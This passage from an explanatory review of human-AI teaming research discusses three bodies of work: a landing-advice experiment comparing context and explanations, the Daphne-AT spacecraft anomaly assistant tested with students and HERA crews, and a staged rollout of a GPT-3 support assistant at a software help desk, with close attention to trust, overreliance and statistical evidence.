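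The benefit of having people mark the charts was less clear. With the reliable adviser, it did not improve decisions, and people tended to find the task more demanding and frustrating. With the unreliable adviser, people who marked the charts did somewhat better, although Srivastava and colleagues found no significant effect on agreement with the adviser. In the larger 2024 data set, marking the charts significantly affected accuracy (p = 0.014), although according to the paper's text, only context and explanations did.

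Marking the charts also added more time than reading the context. The size of the difference is unclear because the 2024 paper reports that a trial with neither context nor an explanation took about three seconds, which is implausibly short for six charts and two decisions. A comparable task for a support worker might be labeling every line of a customer's account before replying. Showing the worker the relevant lines would take less effort and might provide most of the benefit.

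Srivastava and Feigh summarise another experiment in the series, which presented the context in more abstract and more detailed forms. Performance and trust were about the same with each form, so the benefit does not seem to depend on a particular set of screens.

### Why trust did not change with context

After the ten trials, participants rated their trust in the Mission Computer's abilities from −3 to 3. Srivastava and colleagues report that the ratings depended on how reliable it was, and note that people tend to become less forgiving of an AI system once they notice its errors. Context had no significant effect on trust with either adviser (p = 0.48 with the unreliable one). The general trust in technology that participants reported before the experiment also did not predict their decisions.

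Context had a clear effect on people's reliance on the adviser, but not on their trust ratings. Trust in the unreliable adviser fell slightly as people received more context, but the change could easily be due to chance. The ratings therefore do not support the claim, made in the abstract of the journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, that context calibrated people's trust.

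Trust and reliance can diverge in this way because participants give one opinion of the adviser in the questionnaire but decide whether to follow its advice in every trial. Suppose two participants both think the Mission Computer is fairly good. One sees a dust storm over the landing site and rejects the computer's advice to land, while the other sees only the charts and accepts it. They may still have the same opinion of the adviser at the end, particularly because neither learns during the real trials whether the landing would have succeeded.

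In the 2024 data, the adviser was always the unreliable one, which was wrong in four trials out of ten. Average trust in it was still close to 1 in every group, a mildly favourable rating.

The comparison between advisers is weaker than the comparison between groups with the same adviser. Srivastava and colleagues tested the reliable and unreliable advisers in separate experiments, so the participants in the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

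### Context compared with explanations

The 2024 comparison used data from 180 people, all of whom had the adviser that was right 60% of the time. Srivastava and Feigh reused results from the earlier work for people with no help and people with context, then tested new groups who received an explanation, either alone or with context.

People given neither context nor an explanation made the right final decision in about 70% of trials. The average was about 80% with context, an explanation or both, and these three conditions did not differ significantly. Agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40% with each kind of help. Mental demand was significantly higher with help than without it, but frustration was not.

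Srivastava and Feigh nevertheless conclude that context reduces overreliance better than explanations do, mainly because people with only an explanation switched to the adviser's decision slightly more often. This is weak evidence because the measure counts switches to right advice as well as wrong advice, and more switching need not mean more overreliance if the final decisions are equally accurate. The significance test also compares all four groups at once instead of comparing context directly with explanations. The paper reports p < 0.0001 for this test, but the accompanying statistics imply about 0.02.

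The explanations were also unusually helpful. When the adviser was wrong, its one-sentence explanation cited two or three charts that contradicted its verdict or were ambiguous. Those charts were already on the screen, so participants could check them and see that the reason did not support the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected explanations to help under these conditions.

Explanations did not help people reject wrong advice in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment. Context could help in such cases because people can use it to judge the advice independently of the adviser's reasoning. *Show me the evidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes encouraging people to consider the evidence themselves from helping them understand the AI system. An explanation usually starts from the system's answer and cites the facts that support it. If the system has overlooked a dust storm, its explanation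 will probably leave it out too, but someone who has already seen the storm can notice the omission.

The person who makes the final decision therefore needs to know the relevant facts personally. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) makes this point about teams in general, where it is not enough for one member to have information that another needs. In the case of the double payment, an assistant may explain fluently that the second charge is a temporary hold, but a support worker who has just seen that the bank completed both payments will know that this is wrong.

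The landing task was particularly favourable to context because the adviser's mistakes depended on the weather, which one of the screens showed. Context would have helped much less if the mistakes had come from a fault that none of the screens revealed. The context was also the same information that the adviser supposedly used, so on a real spacecraft it would not protect the crew from a broken sensor that gave both them and the adviser false readings.

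People with context also saw the Mission Computer's judgement of the conditions, which was always correct. If it rated the conditions risky but recommended landing, they could notice the contradiction even if they had misread the screens. The experiments cannot separate the benefit of knowing the situation from the benefit of this extra advice. In the groups without context, Srivastava and colleagues inferred situation awareness from people's decisions instead of measuring it directly, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

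### Differences from a real landing

Fixed scripts let the researchers control the experiments by giving every participant the same landings and the same mistakes. But participants could not question the Mission Computer, ask it to consider a dust storm or request another trajectory. The researchers also designed its errors so that novices could detect them. A working system would probably make fewer mistakes, and people who rarely see mistakes may check less carefully than people whose adviser is wrong four times in ten.

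The participants were not flight controllers or astronauts. Trained operators might spot a dangerous trajectory from the charts alone and gain less from the additional screens. Or they might make more use of context, since they would understand how dust or a steep entry angle affects a probe. The experiments cannot show which is more likely. Tests of the Daphne-AT assistant in a NASA habitat are closer to mission conditions.

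No real probe was at risk, and participants had as long as they wanted to decide. Real danger might make people more careful, but a real landing may leave no time to study three screens and six charts. Ten trials are also too few to show whether people would keep reading the context after months with an adviser that was usually right.

Rejecting the advice was also unusually easy because participants who distrusted a landing could abort it and move on to the next trial without having to find an alternative.

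## One spacecraft assistant tested in a laboratory and in a NASA habitat

Participants in the landing experiments could abort the task, but a crew with failing life support has to find and repair the fault, whether or not the advice is good. Daphne-AT (short for "anomaly treatment"), an AI assistant from Texas A&M University, helps with such faults. A team led by the aerospace engineer Daniel Selva tested it on students in a laboratory, then on professionals who lived for 45 days in HERA, a mock spacecraft habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The students did much better with Daphne-AT than without it, but the professionals showed no clear benefit.

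### From alarm to repair

Daphne receives a continuous feed of life-support readings, such as the amounts of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the cabin air. It gets most of its answers from a knowledge graph, a database that records how things are connected. In *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, Selva, Dutta and colleagues (2021) describe how the graph links parts of the life-support system to the faults they can develop, and those faults to repair procedures. Its several hundred entries and links come mainly from procedures that HERA crews already used.

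One of the faults is a failure of the carbon dioxide removal assembly, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air. When it fails, carbon dioxide builds up, oxygen falls and the air may become more humid. Daphne raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range. It then searches for known faults with the same pattern of readings, called a signature, and ranks the possible causes. A crew member decides which diagnosis to accept, opens the matching repair procedure and carries out the steps on the machine. If the readings return to normal, the diagnosis was probably right. Most participants in the laboratory experiments described earlier never got feedback like this.

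Two faults, such as a clogged filter and a faulty sensor, can sometimes produce identical readings. A crew member could tell them apart by looking at the filter, a check that doesn't depend on the sensors, but the first version of Daphne could not use crew observations. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, by Dutta, Josan and colleagues, describes plans for a version that would ask the crew to inspect the filter and then update its diagnosis.

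Selva told the podcast This Week in Space (2025) that the team wanted a system for studying how people work with an assistant, not the most advanced AI possible. Daphne now uses a large language model to handle questions instead of its older fixed templates, but it still looks up most answers in the graph. This makes it less likely to invent facts than a general chatbot, but it has no stored diagnosis for a fault that nobody has entered.

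### Twelve students in the laboratory

The team began with a pilot study of five people, who trained for two hours and then handled four faults with Daphne and four without. They seemed to resolve more faults with Daphne and to find the work less demanding. Five people are enough to test an experiment's set-up but too few to establish much about an assistant.

Josan, Dutta and colleagues recruited 12 people with a background in science or engineering for the main laboratory study, *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*. Their average age was about 25, and Texas A&M Engineering describes them as graduate students with varying knowledge of aerospace engineering. The laboratory had no HERA hardware, so participants used a virtual copy of the habitat to carry out the same repair procedures as HERA crews. Woodruff, Beebe and colleagues had built the copy for this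 purpose and describe it in *3D Interactive Model of HERA to Support ECLSS Anomaly Resolution* (2021).

Each student took part in two sessions, one with Daphne and one without, with five faults to resolve in each. Without Daphne, they had a manual of about ten pages that explained the equipment, its typical faults and how to repair them. The faults varied in complexity, which the researchers measured by how long each took to resolve. This measure combines the difficulty of understanding a fault with the time needed to repair it by hand.

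| | Without Daphne | With Daphne | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 2.7 ± 0.4 | 4.1 ± 0.3 | 0.002 |
| Workload | 65.97 ± 4.81 | 45.53 ± 6.67 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness | 4.41 ± 0.71 | 5.19 ± 0.56 | 0.052 |

The number after each ± is the standard error, or how much the average would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with new people. With Daphne, students resolved about 50% more faults, and their workload on NASA's Task Load Index fell by almost a third. *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the study, reports that they also needed less time.

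The result for situation awareness is less clear. The students rated their own awareness, and the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the journal paper, Josan and colleagues report no significant change in the total score, although two of its three parts improved (the demands on students' attention and their understanding of the situation). The third part is how much attention students gave to the task. It may have fallen if they left some of the monitoring to Daphne, which would have cancelled some of the gain. The total may also have varied too much to show a difference with 12 people.

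Selva said in the interview that Daphne was almost always right in these experiments. The students therefore had little opportunity to overrely on it, and someone who accepted every diagnosis without checking it would have done well. Their workload may also have fallen partly because they checked less. The study shows that a mostly correct assistant helps novices repair familiar kinds of faults under time pressure, but not how the same students would have responded to a wrong diagnosis.

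Even with an assistant this accurate, the students failed to resolve nearly one fault in five. They may have rejected correct advice, made mistakes during the repair or run out of time. These problems need different remedies, and the average number of resolved faults does not show which was most common.

### Crews in the habitat

The first HERA crew to use Daphne was in the habitat from October to December 2021. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, a later abstract by Selva, Josan and colleagues with the same main title as the pilot's, describes the plan for that mission. Each of the four crew members first dealt with six faults alone, three with Daphne and three without. The crew then worked together on six more complex faults, again using Daphne for half.

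The participants in HERA were professionals, including engineers, pilots and nurses. Texas A&M Engineering reports that Daphne had no significant effect on how long they took to resolve faults. Selva said the large benefit seen in the laboratory did not appear in HERA, and called this one of the main surprises of the project.

No full paper on the habitat results seems to be available, only summaries in conference abstracts, the university's article and Selva's interview. These summaries do not give the average times with and without Daphne or the number of faults the crews resolved, so a reader cannot tell whether the crews were a little faster with Daphne, a little slower or about the same.

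The abstract on the first mission is more positive, reporting that "all results so far" showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situation awareness. This may refer only to the laboratory experiments, which the abstract describes just before. If the claim also covers the first HERA crew, the later missions did not confirm it.

The summaries also give different numbers of participants. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports 16 people in four 45-day missions. *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6*, a study of a different tool in the same series of missions, also reports 16 crew members in four missions. But the university's article reports eight crews of four, or 32 people.

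The most likely explanation is that the team ran a second study with four more crews. Selva mentioned two HERA studies in the interview, and NASA's *Mission Success* describes a 45-day mission with a crew of four in the next campaign, though not in connection with Daphne. None of these accounts explains the difference, so this is a guess. If it is right, the trust scores below come from half of the crew members whose data led to the finding about time.

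### Trust scores too close to separate

Participants in both settings filled in the twelve-statement trust questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. Josan reports three averages.

| Setting | Participants | Trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, working alone | 12 | 30.67 | 2.83 |
| Habitat, working alone | 16 | 25.95 | 3.03 |
| Habitat, working in groups of four | The same 16 | 30.60 | 3.14 |

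It would be easy to conclude that the professionals trusted Daphne less than the students did, and that working in a group restored their trust. The standard errors do not support either conclusion. The students and the professionals were different people, so the standard error of the gap between them is

√(2.83² + 3.03²) ≈ 4.1

The 4.72-point gap between the students' and professionals' trust scores is only 1.1 times its standard error. Researchers usually want a gap of about twice the standard error before they conclude that two groups differ. With groups this small, the scores are consistent with the students trusting Daphne anywhere from about 4 points less to about 13 points more than the professionals. If the true gap were 4.72 points and people varied as much as they did here, the team would need roughly 85 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

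The same 16 people gave both habitat scores, which makes that comparison harder to judge. If people who trusted Daphne more when alone also trusted it more in a group, the differences between individuals matter less. For a correlation of r between the two sets of scores, the standard error of the gap is

√(3.03² + 3.14² − 2r × 3.03 × 3.14)

This comes to about 4.4 with no correlation and 3.1 with a correlation of 0.5. The gap of 4.65 would be statistically significant only if the correlation were about 0.75 or higher. Josan gives no correlation, so we can't conclude from the averages that people trusted Daphne more in groups. Crewmates who have spent weeks together may also influence one another's ratings, which would make ratings from 16 of them weaker evidence than ratings from 16 strangers. The groups also worked on harder faults and had already practised alone, so even a clear difference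 could have been caused by something other than working together.

The laboratory and group averages are almost identical, but this doesn't prove that trust was equal in those settings, because the uncertainty is as large as in the other comparisons.

Josan does not give the range of the scale, so it is unclear whether a score of 30 is high. It would be low if the score were the sum of all twelve ratings from 1 to 7, with the five unfavourable ones reversed, because the scale would then run from 12 to 84. It would be high if the score were the seven favourable ratings minus the five unfavourable ones, which would give a range of −28 to 44. The second reading fits better with the laboratory study, where over 70% of participants considered Daphne reliable and trustworthy.

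Selva's account is consistent with these figures. He said trust was not significantly higher in the laboratory than in HERA, and individuals differed a good deal in both. Trust usually grew quickly because Daphne kept being right. A couple of airline pilots were more reluctant to use it. At least one of them was also the mission commander, who felt responsible for the crew and wanted to stay in control. Zhang heard something similar from airline pilots, but Selva's observation is based on only two or three people.

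### Possible reasons for the difference

Daphne had a significant benefit among students but not among professionals. This difference alone does not prove that Daphne helped one group more than the other. To show that, the team would have to compare the size of the benefit in each setting, which requires the habitat averages.

Small samples could explain why the researchers missed a modest benefit, but probably not one as large as the students'. If the laboratory p-value of 0.002 comes from an ordinary paired test, it implies an average improvement of nearly 1.2 times the spread in improvement from person to person. An experiment with 16 people would detect an effect that large about 99% of the time. It would detect an effect half as large only about 58% of the time, or nearly 90% of the time with 32 people. These figures are somewhat too high for HERA, where each person dealt with three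 faults alone in each condition instead of five, which would have made their results noisier. The calculation is also based on the number of faults resolved in the laboratory, while the published habitat result is about time.

Selva thinks much of the difference may come from what people used when they did not have Daphne. In HERA, participants had a one-page emergency chart, based on those used on the International Space Station, that lists each fault's signature, cause and repair procedure. Daphne's graph contains much the same information, so someone who can find the right row of the chart in a few seconds has little use for Daphne. The students had to search a ten-page manual they had only just seen.

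In an invented example, finding the right procedure takes ten minutes with the manual but two with either the chart or Daphne, and the repair takes another 20. Daphne would shorten the job from 30 minutes to 22 in the laboratory but save no time in HERA, even if students and professionals were equally skilled. Similarly, a customer support assistant would appear to save more time if a company compared it with a badly organised help site than with a good one.

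This explanation is also the easiest to test. The team could give some students the manual and others the one-page chart, then measure how much Daphne improves on each. If Daphne's advantage disappeared among students with the chart, the paper procedures would explain most of the difference between the laboratory and HERA results.

The Theory of Technology Dominance would suggest expertise as the explanation, at least for simple faults. Skilled workers at a software help desk also gained less from an assistant than new ones did. Josan (2024), in *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy*, calls the students novices and the habitat participants experts. But being a nurse or an airline pilot doesn't necessarily make someone an expert at repairing a carbon dioxide scrubber. The abstract on the laboratory study also describes the students as "astronaut-like",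 the term Josan uses for the professionals. The crews had more training on the habitat and on Daphne, so their advantage may have come more from that training than from their careers.

The crews also had far more practice than the students, with 45 days with Daphne rather than a couple of hours. As Selva pointed out to the university's news site, the researchers can present only so many faults, and the crews had more chances to resolve different ones. Someone who has already repaired a carbon dioxide removal assembly may recognise the problem the next time without help. Practice with Daphne itself should instead increase the time it saves, because people get faster at using it. Comparing early and late trials could help test whether practice with the faults explains the result. If it does, Daphne should have saved more time early in each mission than near the end.

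Group work could have hidden a benefit from Daphne, since four people can share what they know and one can watch the readings while another makes the repair. Yet the groups faced the more complex faults, where Selva expects Daphne to help most. Separate results for individuals and groups would help, but they would not isolate the effect of teamwork, because the groups had both harder faults and more practice. There were also few group trials. If every mission followed the plan of the first, the four crews would have made 96 attempts with members working alone and only 24 as groups, half of those with Daphne.

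The assistant also worked less well in HERA. The researchers had planned for crews to talk to it, but speech recognition got much worse in the habitat, probably because of echoes. The speech recognition also had to distinguish "two" from "to" and "too", and the crews needed a way to use the assistant while their hands were busy with the hardware. Dutta and colleagues dropped the language interface for the campaign. The crews still had Daphne's screens, but a person in the middle of a repair may find it quicker to glance at a sheet of paper than to go back to a screen. How much the loss of the language interface mattered depends on how much the students had used it, which the abstracts don't include.

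The emergency chart and practice are more convincing explanations than a lack of trust. Both would reduce the benefit of even a perfect assistant, and both differed greatly between the settings, while the trust scores did not clearly differ. But the crews had more of both, and no experiment has yet separated the effect of the chart from that of practice.

Selva hypothesizes more broadly that people do not need an assistant for simple or recurring faults, but that one could help with complex faults whose cause nobody knows. This is plausible for a fault that spreads from one system to another, because a one-page chart cannot list every combination. The team created some scenarios with cascading and simultaneous failures. But Daphne's graph contains known faults and their repairs, so Daphne, like the crew, can help least when a fault is completely new. An assistant would then have to work out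 the cause from how the machines operate, and the HERA results cannot show whether that would help.

### Explaining the diagnosis

The first version of Daphne gave little explanation for its diagnoses. In *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations would help. Participants dealt with simulated faults in two sessions. They received a diagnosis and a recommendation in both sessions, and an explanation of the diagnosis in only one. The researchers measured performance, trust, workload and situation awareness.

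A later experiment made the same comparison but also varied how often the assistant was right. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, divided 30 people into three groups, which used an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone had one session with explanations and one without. With explanations, people performed better, measured by the number of correct diagnoses and the time taken. They also reported more trust, better situation awareness and more confidence in their answers.

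Explanations had a better result here than in Mishra and colleagues' study of used cars. One possible reason is that people can compare an explanation of a fault with the readings, much as participants in the landing experiments could compare the adviser's reasons with the charts. But the explanations may simply have made people follow more advice, both right and wrong, as explanations mostly did in the used-car study.

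Accuracy significantly affected people's performance, workload and confidence, but not their trust, while explanations did raise trust. This gives some reason for concern, because an assistant could gain trust by explaining itself without deserving more of it. However, with about ten people in each accuracy group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of accuracy on trust. Selva said that in later studies with varied accuracy, trust rose when Daphne got diagnoses right and fell when it got them wrong. Both findings can be true if people react to individual mistakes but the averages for small groups vary too much to show a clear difference.

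Accuracy was fixed for each group in that experiment, but a real assistant's certainty will vary between diagnoses. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) gave people a mix of faults that Daphne could diagnose with high or low certainty. Daphne described the likelihood of its diagnosis in words in one session, and gave a number and a detailed justification in the other. When the diagnosis was uncertain, people performed worse, trusted and relied on Daphne less, and felt less confident.

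The drop in reliance is consistent with the theory of combining estimates, under which people should rely less on an assistant when it becomes less accurate and they do not. In most of the laboratory experiments, by contrast, people relied on AI more when decisions became harder, but those participants had no indication of which advice was doubtful. Daphne displayed some measure of likelihood in both sessions, so people had a reason to be more careful with the uncertain diagnoses. Whether their caution was well placed depends on how many of the diagnoses they rejected were wrong.

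The detailed version improved performance most when uncertainty was high. This fits the idea that a reason is most useful when the answer is in doubt, because a crew member can use it to decide what to inspect next. But Dutta and colleagues changed the numbers and the justifications together, so they cannot tell which helped. The difference matters to a crew short of time, because a likelihood of 60% takes a second to read and a detailed justification could take a minute.

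## An AI assistant introduced in stages at a software help desk

The studies of Daphne-AT involved at most a few dozen people and simulated faults. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed thousands of support workers at one software company as they dealt with real customers, some with an AI assistant and some without. Workers solved 15% more problems per hour with the assistant. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025.

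### The help desk and its assistant

The company sells business software to small and medium-sized firms in the United States. Most of its support workers are in the Philippines and answer technical questions by chat, such as how to pay an employee or get back into a locked account. Chats average about 40 minutes, and workers spend much of that time finding out what is wrong. Customers go to whichever worker is free, so the best workers do not get more of the hard questions. Workers usually receive an hourly wage plus bonuses, mostly for handling more chats and solving a larger share of them.

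The assistant used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The assistant's developer trained the model further on the company's past chats, including how long each one took and whether it solved the problem. The developer also marked which chats came from the company's best workers, so the assistant would learn to imitate them. During a chat, it suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the support worker saw these, and could use, edit or ignore them.

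Suppose a customer writes that they cannot track employees' hours on business trips. If they have the premium version of the software, something is broken and the support worker has to find the fault. If they have the standard version, they need to upgrade. The assistant could suggest the right reply if the customer had mentioned their version earlier in the chat.

The assistant made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a question. Even when it was working normally, 30 to 40% of chats had no suggestions. Workers therefore probably saw less bad advice than they would have from an assistant that always answered.

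GPT-3 is much weaker than current models, so the results describe an early tool. A better assistant might help even the most skilled workers, who gained almost nothing from this one. It might also be right so often that people stop checking it.

### How a staged rollout identifies an effect

The records cover 3 million chats by 5,172 support workers between September 2019 and June 2021. Of these workers, 1,636 received the assistant, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Each needed a three-hour online training session, which only two people could give, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait too long. The average share of a team's workers with the assistant rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021.

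Workers with the assistant solved 2.5 problems per hour, while those who never received it solved 1.7. But the first group already solved 2.0 per hour before receiving it, so the gap of 0.8 exaggerates the benefit. Comparing the same workers before and after could also mislead, because new workers get faster with practice and questions are harder in some months.

A staged rollout allows a better comparison, called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much performance changes among workers who receive the tool, then subtract the change over the same period among workers still waiting for it. Here is an invented example with two workers.

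| | Problems solved per hour in October | Problems solved per hour in December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the assistant in November | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| Still waiting in December | 1.8 | 2.1 | +0.3 |

The estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 problems per hour. Comparing the two workers in December would give 0.5, and comparing the first worker's October and December figures would give 0.6.

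The method allows the two workers to start at different levels but assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the assistant the first worker would also have improved by 0.3. If managers gave the assistant first to people who were already improving quickly, the estimate would be too high. For example, if the first worker would have improved by 0.5 anyway, the assistant added only 0.1.

Researchers can check whether the improvement began when the assistant was introduced, though they can't observe what would have happened without it. At this company, the number of problems solved per hour jumped in the first month with the assistant, rose slightly in the second and then stayed at about that level. Practice alone would usually produce a more gradual rise.

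Brynjolfsson and colleagues first estimated a gain of 0.47 problems solved per hour, adjusting only for the month and the workers' location. The estimate fell to 0.37 when they compared each worker with their own earlier performance, and to 0.30 when they also adjusted for time in the job. The 15% gain in their main result is this 0.30 divided by the starting average of 1.97.

Managers chose the order in which workers received the tool, so the order was not random. To reduce this problem, the researchers ran another analysis based on when the assistant first reached each worker's team, and the estimate rose to 0.55.

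A staged rollout can also give a misleading estimate when workers who already have the tool are in the comparison group. If someone who started using the assistant in October is still improving because of it in December, a November starter compared with that person will seem to have gained too little. Four statistical methods designed to avoid this problem gave estimates from 0.22 to 0.58, or about 11% to 29%. All the analyses found a gain, but its size is less certain than the single figure of 15% makes it seem.

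The company had also run a small randomised pilot in August 2020, with about 50 workers. This could have provided stronger evidence, but the researchers did not know who was in the control group. They instead compared the 22 workers who received the assistant with everyone who did not yet have it, which loses the main advantage of randomisation. They found a gain of 0.20 problems solved per hour.

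### More chats, but about the same success rate

With the assistant, the average chat was 3.7 minutes shorter, down from 43 minutes. Workers handled 0.37 more chats per hour, up from 2.4, a rise of about 15%. Shorter chats alone would produce a smaller rise, so workers were probably also handling more chats at once.

The share of chats that solved the problem rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Customer satisfaction hardly changed. Solving 82% of the 0.37 extra chats per hour would mean 0.30 more problems solved per hour, which matches the entire estimated gain. This match is approximate because some subcontractors did not consistently record whether chats solved the problem, but it suggests that the assistant mainly helped workers handle more chats and did little to help them solve problems they could not have solved before.

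The company used a chat's text and the customer's later contacts to estimate whether the chat had solved the problem. This measure resembles a count of retrials and shares some of its weaknesses. But customers asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often when workers had the assistant, so there is no sign that the extra speed annoyed them.

### Who gained

The researchers ranked workers by their speed, success rate and customer satisfaction over three months and divided them into five skill groups. They also grouped workers by how long they had held the job when they received the assistant.

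| Skill | Extra problems solved per hour | Time in the job | Extra problems solved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
| Second fifth | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

The least skilled workers solved 36% more problems per hour. The gains did not fall steadily with skill or experience. They were largest in the lowest group, similar in the three middle groups and close to zero in the highest. (News reports and summaries often give the figures from the Brynjolfsson and colleagues draft of April 2023, which were 14% on average and 34% for new and low-skilled workers.)

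Some workers in the lowest group may have had a bad few months and would have recovered without the AI assistant. If this explained the pattern, workers in the top group should have got worse after an unusually good few months. The researchers found that performance rose over time at every skill level, which makes this explanation less likely.

A better explanation is that the assistant had learned from the company's best workers. Its suggestions gave new workers methods that would otherwise take months to pick up, but the best workers already used those methods. Workers who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems per hour after two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. The comparison is rough, because many people leave this kind of job within a year and those who stay may be better at it.

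New workers also solved a larger share of problems when they had the assistant. This goes against the Theory of Technology Dominance's warning about novices. One reason may be that the assistant read the chat itself, so new workers could not enter the wrong information, and the customer could object if a suggestion did not work.

Among the most skilled workers and those with more than a year in the job, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell by small but statistically significant amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendations distracted these workers, or that accepting an adequate reply was easier than writing a better one. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The next section returns to the question with an experiment that included Alibaba's top performers.

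The decline could also affect the assistant. Its developer trained it on the best workers' chats, so if those workers start sending the assistant's suggestions, later versions will have fewer original solutions to learn from. The researchers found no sign of this during the study. Workers who received later versions gained about as much in their first month as those who received earlier ones.

### How often workers followed the suggestions

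The developer counted a suggestion as followed if the worker copied it or typed something very similar. By this measure, average adherence was 38%, and the middle half of workers' monthly figures lay between 23% and 50%. Adherence varied almost as much within teams as across the company, so it did not depend mainly on whether a manager liked the tool.

This measure includes replies that the worker would have written anyway. It also misses some kinds of influence, such as when a worker reads a suggestion, realises they forgot to ask which version the customer has, and asks in their own words. Because nobody recorded whether each suggestion was right, an adherence of 38% could reflect good judgement, underreliance or a mixture of underreliance and overreliance.

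Adherence generally rose over time. Among the third of workers who had followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, it began below 20% and rose by more than half by the fifth month. Among the third who had followed the most, it stayed just above 50%. Some of the increase in the lowest group could be a return to normal after an unusually low first month, but adherence also rose among workers at every level of skill and experience.

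Workers with over a year in the job followed 30% of suggestions at first, compared with 37% for those with less than three months. After five months the two groups differed little. The initial gap fits the prediction that experienced people rely less on advice, although it was small. More and less skilled workers followed suggestions at similar rates throughout.

Workers who followed more suggestions in their first month also gained more from the assistant.

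| Adherence in the first month | Extra problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.21 |
| Second fifth | 0.23 |
| Middle fifth | 0.29 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.31 |
| Highest fifth | 0.43 |

Workers chose how many suggestions to follow, and those who followed more may have had more to gain. So a manager might not double the lowest group's gain by getting them to follow as many suggestions as the highest group.

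Suppose a new worker and an experienced worker each see 100 suggestions, and 60 are better than what the new worker would have written, but only 30 are better than what the experienced worker would have written. If both follow only the suggestions that help them, the new worker will have twice the adherence and probably a larger gain. If a manager then tells the experienced worker to follow 60, the extra 30 will be no better than the worker's own replies, and some will be worse.

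Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that if following few of the suggestions had been the right choice for some workers, they would have kept doing so. Instead, those workers followed more over time, perhaps because they found them useful. That is plausible, but the most skilled workers also followed more over time, although they solved hardly any more problems per hour and the quality of their work fell slightly. They may have valued the suggestions mainly for saving them effort.

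A company could test the effect of adherence by encouraging a random half of its workers to follow more suggestions, then comparing how many problems each half solved. It would also need to check the suggestions, because following more of them might help workers resolve billing questions but make them worse at fixing technical faults.

### Common and rare problems

The assistant was trained on many examples of common problems, so its advice was probably better on those than on rare ones. But workers also know how to handle common problems, and even a new worker can usually reset a password without help. The assistant should save the most time on problems where its advice goes well beyond what the worker already knows, and those may not be the problems where it is most accurate.

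To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Google's Gemini language model to sort the chats by topic. Half of all chats were about either payroll and taxes or account access. Rarer topics included taking child support payments out of an employee's wages and complying with international tax treaties.

| How common the topic was | Reduction in chat length |
|---|---|
| Most common (half of chats) | 11% |
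| Fairly common (next quarter) | 12% |
| Fairly rare (next 15%) | 14% |
| Rarest (last 10%) | 12% |

The assistant saved the most time on fairly rare topics, though the differences were small. It may have had too few examples of the rarest topics to help as much with them. The pattern was clearer when the researchers allowed for how common each topic was overall and looked at each worker's own experience with it. Chats became 10% shorter on the topics a worker had handled most often and 14% shorter on those they had handled least.

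This fits the theory of combining estimates, under which people should gain more from advice when their own judgement is weak and the assistant's is not. However, the analysis measured only how long chats lasted, because the company did not record whether each chat solved the problem. A quick chat about an obscure tax rule may have ended with the wrong answer. The researchers also did not report adherence by topic, so the results do not show whether workers relied on the assistant more for unfamiliar problems.

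The topic labels were imprecise too. When three people sorted the same 100 chats, all three agreed on the topic of only 30. Gemini's label matched theirs on 87% of those 30, and matched the majority label on 66% of the chats where at least two people agreed. Errors like these would tend to hide real differences between topics.

The study provides stronger evidence about familiarity than about task complexity, because rare problems aren't necessarily complex. An unusual tax form may need only one box ticked, while a common payroll error may depend on an employee's hours, state, benefits and previous corrections.

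### What happened when the assistant stopped working

After they received the assistant, the least skilled workers began to write more like the most skilled. The similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Workers' English also became more fluent. But copying the assistant's suggestions would produce both changes, even if the workers had learned nothing.

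Outages provide a better test. The assistant occasionally failed for a few minutes or hours, as on 10 September 2020, when an engineer's test crashed the system and almost no chats had suggestions. During an outage, chats should have gone back to their old length if workers had only been copying suggestions, but stayed shorter if workers had learned which questions to ask.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some evidence that workers learned from the assistant. When an outage came soon after a worker had received the assistant, the change in chat length was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In several later periods, chats during outages were about 4 to 9 minutes shorter than before the worker had the assistant, although the last two estimated reductions were only 2 to 3 minutes. The improvement was clearest among workers who had followed many suggestions in their first month, while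 those who had followed few showed no consistent improvement.

The researchers conclude that workers gained lasting skills, particularly by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded. There are several reasons for caution:

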